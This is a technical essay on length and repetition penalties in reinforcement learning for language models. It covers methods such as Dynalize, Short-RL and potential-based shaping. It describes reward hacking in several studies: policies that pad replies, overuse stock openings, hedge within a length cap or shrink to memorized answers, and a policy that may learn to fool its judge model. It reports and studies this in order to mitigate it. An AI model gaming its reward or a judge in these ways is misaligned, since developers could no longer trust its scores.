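GDPO, from Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, also adds the length score to the quality score, but only after turning each into an advantage. It then normalizes the result across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

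Separate normalization doesn't prevent sign reversals. For the four answers in the earlier table, equal weights give the best answer −0.39 and the below-average third answer +0.13. With a length weight of 0.25, the scores are +0.91 and −0.30, so both signs are correct. The right weight depends on the group, so QGLAS adapts its bonus.

The method can still improve on a plain sum when there are several goals. Liu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with rewards for passing tests, staying within a length limit and running without errors. On Codeforces problems, the model passed about the same share of tests as with ordinary GRPO (69.4% versus 69.5%), but fewer of its answers were too long (13.6% versus 16.9%).

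### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

All of these methods change what the policy is trying to achieve. *Potential-based shaping*, an older idea from reinforcement learning, gives extra feedback during an answer without doing so. A function called the *potential* assigns a number to every partial answer, and each new token earns:

extra reward = discount factor × potential after the token − potential before the token

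Suppose the potential is −0.6 after the prompt, moves to −0.4 and then −0.5 as the model writes, and ends at 0. With a discount factor of 1, the extra rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to +0.6. An answer of a thousand tokens would also get +0.6, because the intermediate values cancel. Every answer to the same prompt gets the same extra total, so their ranking doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this holds only if the potential is zero at the end.

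By contrast, a direct penalty of 0.001 per token subtracts 0.1 from a 100-token answer and 1.0 from a 1,000-token answer, which can change how the answers rank. Ordinary bonuses also lack the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer runs.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a potential for language models. They trained a model to predict, at each token, how much of the answer remains. A token that brings the end closer than expected would earn a positive extra reward, and a token that opens a long digression would earn a negative one. They recommend freezing this model while the policy trains, but they have not yet tested this approach in reinforcement learning.

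The idea has limited use against length growth. GRPO normally gives each answer a single reward and subtracts the group's average, which would remove the shared total. The extra rewards could help only in a method such as PPO that evaluates individual tokens. They might speed up learning there, but the best policy would still produce long answers if the reward model scores them higher.

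## Penalties written during training: Dynalize

The length and repetition rules described so far were all written before training began, so a habit that nobody foresaw could spread unchecked. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports one such habit in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of the word. A reward meant to encourage that personality also favored metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread to answers without the personality. A single use of "goblin" is harmless, and an n-gram test on one answer would not detect the pattern.

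In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at the health-care company Sword Health published *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. It introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for such habits during training. One language model writes penalties and another applies them. The penalties are not rule-based in the strict sense, because no fixed program computes them. They resemble the written rules that Mu and colleagues had a language model grade, except that the list changes during training.

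### How the loop works

The main score still comes from a reward model. The penalties are added in a loop:

1. Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer (GLM 5.2) receives 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores and the current penalties.
2. It looks for a flaw in answers that scored above their group's average, and describes it in a sentence or two. The flaw has to appear in at least two groups.
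3. Another check discards the proposal if it overlaps with a current penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty.
4. A smaller model, the judge (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), checks every new rollout against the whole list in a single pass.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

The reward is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose a reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once. If both habits are on the list, its reward drops to 0.4, and a plain reply that scores 0.9 beats it.

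Both reward models in the study follow a standard design, in which the gap between two scores gives the estimated probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference, so one penalty cancels only a slight preference, while four cancel a preference of 88%. Baldo and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a penalty has the same weight in every group.

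The proposer is better at finding common habits than rare ones. If a habit occurs in 10% of answers, independently of the prompt, it will appear in at least two of the 16 sampled groups about 84% of the time. For a habit that occurs in 1% of answers, the chance is about 4%, so the method cannot replace GLM-4.5's search for prompts that trigger rare faults.

A habit can also become too common to correct, because a penalty has no effect when all 16 answers in a group trigger it. If 60% of answers have the habit, this almost never happens, but at 99% it would happen in about 85% of groups. *DR Tulu* (2025), an earlier method that updates a checklist while training a model to write research reports, drops criteria on which all answers score the same. Dynalize would keep the penalty, so finding a habit early helps.

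### Results in counseling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The counseling task was to write the next reply in a conversation with a patient, scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The creative writing task was to write short stories, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

They tested the counseling model on MindEval (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), which was also developed at Sword Health. One language model plays 50 patients, and another grades each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For creative writing, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, in which a judge grades 96 stories and the total score ranges from 0 to 100.

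| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on both tests peaked and then fell. Training with penalties ended with a lower reward model score but better results on both tests.

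Stopping the ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have closed almost three-quarters of the final gap on both tests. The model trained with penalties would still have scored higher, by 0.11 points in counseling and 1.6 in writing, but Baldo and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Early stopping also requires a reliable test of when quality has peaked.

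GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations, which might have favored the method. When Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the same conversations, the gaps at step 200 were larger, at 0.52 and 0.70 points compared with 0.43 for GLM 5.2.

Baldo and colleagues used a version of the counseling test, MindEval, that also penalizes length. It lowers all five grades if more than 10% of the counselor's turns exceed four sentences. When Pombal and colleagues added this rule to their evaluation, the average scores of all 12 models fell, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropping from 3.83 to 3.21. The model trained without penalties wrote longer replies, so some of its decline probably reflects length alone.

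About half of the late gap in counseling came from one criterion, AI-specific communication quality, which covers robotic language, repeated phrases and formulaic replies. Its score averaged 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

Baldo and colleagues compared their method only with the reward model by itself. A fixed limit of four sentences might have produced much of the counseling gain using far fewer resources. Pombal and colleagues found that telling models to write shorter turns raised the average score, even when the grading left out the length rule.

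### "Okay" and "galactic"

With the reward model alone, the policy came to repeat the same words across answers. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every creative-writing story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These results come from prompts outside the training data, so the policy had learned general habits.

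Human preferences may be part of the cause. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluators preferred texts with more of the words that models overuse after learning from human feedback.

With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty for conversational filler, added at step 47, covered it. That penalty gives "Okay, so" as an example. The judge gets only one reply and its conversation, so it can't detect that an opening has become too common across conversations, and it penalizes every instance, including harmless ones. No penalty mentions "galactic", but one added at step 40 covers stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale.

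By the end of training, more than 90% of the counseling replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average reply showed fewer than two.

In one example, a patient said that irritation had "kinda" taken over. The model trained without penalties replied with about 200 words, retelling the patient's week, suggesting three exercises and asking two questions. The model trained with penalties asked in about 30 words what that had looked like. This reply still opened with "Got it" and contained two questions, so some of the habits remained.

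### How many of these habits could a fixed rule catch?

Fourteen of the 20 counseling penalties mention added length or padding, such as restating what the patient said or explaining the science behind a simple exercise. Several of the 15 writing penalties also concern padding, including repeated epilogues and new villains who repeat the same conflict. The proposer's instructions already listed length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults, so the penalties partly reflect what the researchers expected to find.

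A program could detect some of the habits once a developer knew about them.

| Habit | Could a fixed program detect it? |
|---|---|
| Replies that open with "Okay" | Yes, by checking the first word |
| Dashes between nearly all clauses | Yes, by counting them |
| Two or more questions in a reply | Mostly, by counting question marks |
| Stories of well over 2,000 words | Yes, with a word limit |
| A line from the prompt used as a refrain | Yes, by comparing the story with the prompt |
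| An explanation that the patient didn't ask for | No |
| A skeptic who changes sides after one short speech | No |

The main difficulty with the habits in the top five rows is noticing them. The others also require a judgment about meaning, which a fixed program can't make reliably.

Faults are harder than merits to list before training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined checklists for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded something an answer should contain, while only 8.6% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. They also trained a model on medical checklists with a strong judge, and had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when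 they did not. Conciseness fell most, by 2.91 points on a seven-point scale. Dynalize avoids this imbalance by using its list only for faults and leaving merits to the reward model.

### Habits in the reasoning and across turns

Repeated habits also spread to reasoning that the reward model never scored. In creative writing training without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits rewarded in the answer can carry over to the reasoning because the model bases its answer on that reasoning.

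This weakens NVIDIA's argument about Nemotron 3 Nano, whose reward model also received only the final answer. Training can change the reasoning in ways that the reward doesn't directly measure. It is unclear whether naming the forum raised the policy's scores or merely became common along with something else that did.

Baldo and colleagues also trained the policy on longer conversations, in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply together with the earlier ones, so it could in principle give lower scores to a counselor who opens every turn with "Okay". Without penalties, MindEval scores still rose and then fell, as they had before, while the reward model's score kept increasing. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

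Many of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and questions that offer a choice of answers. In these runs, each penalty counted only once per conversation, so a habit that appeared in all four replies lowered the reward no more than a habit that appeared in one. Reducing a habit therefore didn't raise the reward unless the policy avoided it for the whole conversation.

### Retraining the reward model

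To keep the reward model from favoring bad habits, Baldo and colleagues used the penalties to build about 15,000 new training pairs and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a high score from the old reward model, while the other reply triggered at least one penalty.

The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test preferences (78.61% compared with 78.48%), and training a policy on it alone produced the same rise and fall on MindEval. The researchers then ran Dynalize with the new reward model and report that most of the 15 resulting penalties were different. But stacked questions, long restatements and unrequested clinical explanations appear on both lists, so retraining evidently didn't remove those biases.

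One new rule penalized replies that were too short, such as "Night." at the end of a conversation. The new pairs mostly taught the reward model to score padding lower, which may have made it favor brevity too much. A fixed upper limit on length would not have detected this.

### Cost, predictability and auditing

Unlike a fixed program, Dynalize needs a judge call for every rollout. With 512 rollouts per step, that is about 102,000 calls over 200 steps. The proposer runs at most 40 times, in the background, so it hardly slows training. Baldo and colleagues don't report the total cost.

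*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related method that searches more thoroughly, used language models to analyze every rollout and revise a checklist throughout training. This took about 2.7 million tokens per step. Running the analysis in the background lengthened training by about 5%, compared with 92% when training waited for each update. Dynalize should need far less analysis, because its proposer reads only 32 rollouts every five steps.

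The reward is also less predictable. The same reply can lose nothing at step 20 and 1.5 points at step 180, and a different reward model leads to a different list of penalties. Developers can read each penalty in plain language and see when it was added, which makes the method easier to audit than a reward model. But the judge has to interpret phrases such as "over-elaborate", which are much less exact than a 100-character limit.

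Auditing matters because Dynalize does not test whether an existing penalty is fair. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes flawed criteria, which need rewriting, from missing ones, which need adding. Dynalize can add penalties, but a mistaken one stays on the list as long as the policy keeps triggering it.

Overlapping penalties can also count the same fault several times, despite the check for duplicates. Five of the counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, so a single explanation could lose 2.5 points if all five were active at once. Explaining a technique is sometimes good counseling, and MindEval rewards accurate explanations. The clinical accuracy score rose from 3.54 to 3.73, so there is no sign that the policy learned to explain too little.

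### Can the policy exploit the judge?

A policy can pass a fixed repetition test by changing a few words, but a developer can find that loophole by reading the code. A judge model's mistakes are harder to foresee, and the policy may learn to exploit them during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this risk by counting the checklist items for which a policy had newly earned credit but which three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical items that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

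In Dynalize, the corresponding danger is that the judge fails to detect a disguised version of a penalized habit. Baldo and colleagues used the same judge to apply the penalties and to count the habits afterward, so the count could understate how many remained. But exploitation can't explain the whole improvement, because separate judges gave the finished model higher grades on MindEval.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for the problem. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one grade the same answers to prompts unlike those used in training. If the training judge's grades rise much faster than the stronger judge's, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

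Developers can also rely less on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs for the criteria they can check and model judgments for the rest. In Dynalize, a program could replace the judge in checking for "Okay" and dashes once the proposer had found these patterns.

A developer might use the proposer in one training run and then keep the resulting list fixed for the next. In *AMARIS*, training from the start with the final checklist kept 70% to 100% of the gain from updating it continuously, depending on the test. Dynalize's final list would leave out the penalties it had retired, so the developer would need to restore them to stop the behaviors they penalized from returning.

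## Side effects of length and repetition penalties

Some of the penalties described so far made models worse. A strong penalty on repeated three-token sequences lowered HAPO's accuracy in mathematics, and GR3 lost quality when a difference in length reversed the sign of an advantage. KuaiRP's memory scores also fell slightly, perhaps by chance. Other studies report worse failures, including models whose answers shrank to a few tokens. Most of these studies used mathematics or logic, so their numbers don't transfer directly to chat, but chat developers use similar formulas.

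### Answers that shrink to almost nothing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, describe two kinds of failure. In *length collapse*, answers become much shorter while the training reward keeps rising. The researchers observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the cosine reward. In *training collapse*, the reward falls along with the length. This occurred with ALP, a length penalty that depends on the question's difficulty.

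The table shows average accuracy and length on five tests, four in mathematics and one in science (GPQA).

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.3% (745 tokens) | 15.9% (697) |
| With the cosine reward | 33.7% (463) | 9.5% (9) |
| With Kimi k1.5's length term | 35.9% (424) | 13.3% (98) |
| With a conciseness score for right answers only | 42.5% (597) | 16.4% (425) |

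Nine tokens leave room for little more than a final answer. The Llama model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell from 28.8% to 10.0%, but on GPQA it fell only from 31.3% to 25.8%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as rote memorization of final answers. That would explain how the reward could rise in training while accuracy fell on new problems.

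The collapse is surprising because the cosine reward led Yeo and colleagues' model to pad its answers. That reward favors long wrong answers over short ones, so it should discourage short guesses. A mistake in the formula might explain the collapse. Wang and colleagues print it with the start and end values swapped, as does the original paper. If their code has the same swap, short wrong answers would have scored higher than long ones.

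Their remedy uses a 3-billion-parameter model that scores conciseness from 0.1 to 1. It takes account of repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length. The reward is:

reward = correctness × [1 + α × conciseness × (annealing term + difficulty term)]

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however concise it is. The annealing term falls from 1 to 0.37 during training. The difficulty term rises from 1 to 2.72 as more of the group's answers are correct, so the pressure to be concise is greater on easy questions. At the start of training, with an α of 1 and half the group's answers correct, a correct answer gets a reward of 3.38 if its conciseness score is 0.9 and 1.79 if its score is 0.3.

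Correctness on the validation problems was 9.8% lower when the reward included the conciseness score for all answers, which supports limiting the score to correct answers.

The gain in average accuracy over plain GRPO is less convincing. For Qwen2.5-7B, it came from GPQA and from AMC-23, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Accuracy fell slightly on the two larger mathematics tests, from 78.2% to 76.0% and from 39.2% to 37.7%. It is safer to conclude that the method kept accuracy about level while using 20% fewer tokens.

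### Collapse without a length penalty

Answers can also shrink when the reward contains no length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. With plain GRPO and a reward for the right option and the correct format, response length fell almost to zero over 400 steps. The model could pick an option without explaining it, and explanations earned no reward.

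A developer who finds very short answers after training with a length penalty therefore needs a comparison run without the penalty to tell whether it caused them. In this study, accuracy still rose during plain GRPO, from 65.2% to 75.2% on one test, so the collapse in length would have been easy to miss if length hadn't been recorded.

Yu and colleagues then added a checklist score for the reasoning, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Without a length penalty, responses grew longer and longer, and their length became unstable. With both terms, length stayed in a narrow range. The full reward was:

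reward = 0.9 × correct answer + 0.1 × format + 0.5 × checklist score + 0.15 × (1 − reasoning length ÷ 256)

Every 100 tokens of reasoning lower the score by about 0.06. If a checklist has five equal items, meeting one more adds 0.1, so it raises the total score only if it takes fewer than about 170 extra tokens. A right answer adds 0.9, and the length penalty reaches 0.6 at the maximum of 1,024 tokens, so the length term alone can't make a short wrong answer score higher than a long right one.

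The table shows accuracy on three audio tests when the researchers changed the weight on the length term.

| Weight on the length term | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.20 to reasoning that had become too short. Scores at that setting are still about the same as with no length term, so the stronger penalty no longer helped but did little harm. Two of the tests have only 1,000 questions each, so differences of about one point could be chance.

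The remedy also depends on a good judge model. When a weaker model, GPT-audio-1.5, wrote and applied the checklists, accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO.

### Length rewards that start too early

The developers of Kimi k1.5 added their length reward only in a later phase of training, because it slowed learning at the start. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested this reward from the first step. They trained one model on logic puzzles and others on mathematics, and compared the results with ordinary training and with their own method, Short-RL. The mathematics column below shows one of three setups.

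| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% (2,632 tokens) | 47.2% (3,072) |
| Kimi's length reward from the start | 9% (33) | 0.0% (9) |
| Short-RL | 93% (535) | 48.0% (1,700) |

In the other two mathematics setups, Kimi's length reward also left accuracy at or near zero. The lengths in the table come from the end of training.

Kimi's formula shows how this can happen:

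length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The length term applies in full to right answers but applies to wrong answers only when it is negative, so only long wrong answers lose points. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Their length terms are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.50. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.82 for the two shortest answers, 0 for the third and −1.63 for the longest. Without the length term, all four advantages would be 0.

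Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers, so the model learns mainly to write less. Shorter attempts solve fewer problems, which produces more groups with only wrong answers, and the decline continues. As with other added length terms, a smaller weight doesn't help in these groups. On the logic puzzles, where the researchers used a related algorithm, the risk of collapse remained even with weights as low as 0.01.

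Yuan and colleagues also measured how varied the model's outputs were in wording, sentence structure and meaning. Variety gradually declined under Kimi's length reward. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce a better approach if the model sometimes produces it.

Short-RL changes the length reward in three ways:

- Only right answers receive it, and the program compares their lengths only with those of other right answers.
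- Right answers within a set distance of the shortest one (200 tokens for the logic puzzles) all get the full bonus.
- The length reward is off for any batch whose accuracy is well below the best so far. On the logic puzzles, the allowed gap was five percentage points.

The third rule pauses the length reward whenever accuracy drops, because the model may then need longer responses to work out a better method. The reward can apply from the first batch rather than only late in training, since accuracy in that batch necessarily equals the best so far.

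On the logic puzzles, the first two changes together preserved variety, but accuracy was unstable until the third was added. Removing the 200-token allowance lowered accuracy, while allowances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked well. Accuracy also fell when the length reward stayed on regardless of how well the model was doing.

Average length during training fell by 40% on the logic puzzles, and final accuracy rose by 14 points. In the three mathematics setups, length fell by 11% to 33%, and the change in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to +1.7 points. The method therefore clearly improved accuracy only on the puzzles. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that two of its three rules need settings that may not suit another task.

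### Why a model may need long answers first

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, offer an explanation for why long answers can be necessary early on. They trained small models to find the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Some training examples included a bit-by-bit solution, and the rest gave only the answer.

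In one experiment on finding the parity of 50 bits, a quarter of the examples were long. The model learned to solve the task when it wrote out the steps, but its short answers were still guesses, right half the time. A reward for short correct answers therefore could not teach it to find parity in one step and would only have reinforced lucky guesses.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness solved the problem by making long answers more common. In the simplest version, the algorithm keeps the right answers and trains the model to imitate them. If p is the share of long answers, the new share is:

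new share = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

The share rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73% over three rounds. Once it passes one-third, the model's most likely output is a long, correct solution. In the experiments, accuracy quickly rose from about 50% to 100%.

Suppose we add a length penalty to this calculation, so that training gives a long right answer only 80% as much weight as a short one. The share of long answers still rises, but more slowly, from 25% to 35% and then 46%. If the weight is only 40%, the share falls to 21% and then 18%, and the model guesses more often. At 50% the share stays the same, because a long answer is twice as likely to be right as a guess.

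The danger is smaller when guesses are rarely right. A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion tries, so even under a heavy length penalty, almost all right answers would come from long solutions. But this holds only if the reward doesn't favor short wrong answers over long ones. Kimi's length reward does favor them, which helps explain why it failed in mathematics too.

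Chat may be closer to the parity task in this respect. A short, vague reply can get a decent score from a judge model, so a length penalty could make such replies common before the chat model has learned to write better ones.

Starting a length penalty later gives the model time to learn a skill before it is pushed to use that skill in shorter answers. Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could fail when it began too early in a model's training, even though answers became longer. In a variation with partly worked solutions, they also studied how the effect of a length penalty depends on the amount of earlier training. The penalty can lead the model to replace full solutions with partly worked ones only if the model already gets some of the partly worked ones right.

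### Getting around a length cap

A fixed length limit can hide the growth it was meant to prevent. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that TikTok uses to rewrite search queries. The model receives a query and the video the user has just watched, and writes a more specific query that helps the search engine rank results. The reward is higher if the rewrite matches videos users clicked, and lower if it matches videos they ignored. A cap limits the number of tokens.

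During a pilot, rewrites grew longer from week to week and more of them reached the cap, while relevance scores kept improving. Wen and colleagues identified two causes.

The model added words within the length cap to cover several things the user might want. For example, someone who has watched a video about a sports car might search for "jaguar". The rewrite "jaguar car review" covers one intent, while "jaguar car review price interior top speed" covers several and can match more of the clicked videos. The extra words incur no penalty as long as the rewrite stays within the cap.

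The reward also scored a rewrite cut off by the cap in the same way as one that had ended naturally, so it did not reward the model for stopping.

The researchers added one factor for each problem:

reward = base reward × (target length ÷ length)^λ × cut-off factor

The length factor is 1 for any rewrite at or below the target, and the cut-off factor is 1 for any rewrite that ends naturally. With a target of 20 tokens, a λ of 0.1 and a cut-off factor of 0.95 (all invented values), a 25-token rewrite that ends naturally keeps 97.8% of its reward. A 30-token rewrite that the cap cuts off keeps 91.2%. Small differences like these can affect training because the method compares rewrites of the same query and trains on the best and worst. It does this with preference optimization instead of GRPO.

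To test the fix, Wen and colleagues trained two versions on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

| | Without the two factors | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off at the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The rise in relevance is slightly puzzling, because if hedging had raised this score, discouraging it should have lowered it. Perhaps the extra words matched videos in the training data but were less useful for new queries. The cap still cut off more than a third of the rewrites, so the fix only reduced the problem.

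TikTok also checks each week's new model for changes in length, the share of cut-off rewrites and how predictable the text is. The model must pass these checks and score higher on the reward measures. The company rejected four of 20 weekly candidates, three of them because of these checks. Chat developers could monitor the same signs, especially if they use overlong filtering, which likewise keeps cut-off answers from affecting training.

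### What a right answer can leave out

Tests that check only the final answer can miss a loss of useful content. Wang and colleagues give the example of finding every x for which x² ÷ (x − 3)² is at least zero. The model trained with plain GRPO explained its solution in several steps, while the model trained with the cosine reward wrote only the final intervals. Both answers were correct, but a student couldn't learn from the second why 3 is excluded. The model trained with their conciseness score gave the reason in a few sentences, although one example can't show how reliably it does so.

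Accuracy may rise even as the explanation disappears. On GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Kimi's length term cut Qwen2.5-7B's average response from 628 tokens to 88, while accuracy rose from 29.8% to 32.3%. On MATH-500, which isn't multiple-choice, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 66.4%. A developer who tested only on multiple-choice questions would have missed this drop.

In chat, a length penalty might remove a warning, an exception or a reason to doubt the answer. None of these five studies measured whether this happens or whether the remaining statements become less accurate. The closest evidence comes from *How2Everything*, where training toward a reference length produced answers that failed more often than longer ones, though padding may explain part of the difference.

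To find out whether a length penalty makes a model omit necessary information, researchers could train the same model with and without the penalty, then test both on questions for which experts have listed the necessary facts and warnings. They would need to count how many of these each model includes by default and how many it includes when the user asks for more detail. Asking an existing model to be brief wouldn't settle the question, because a user can withdraw that request, while a training penalty might leave the model less able to give a full explanation when asked.

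Yuan and colleagues caution against favoring shorter outputs in creative writing. Their method assumes a long reasoning process followed by a short, definite answer, so much of the text can be cut without changing the result. That assumption doesn't hold for stories, where the text itself is the result.
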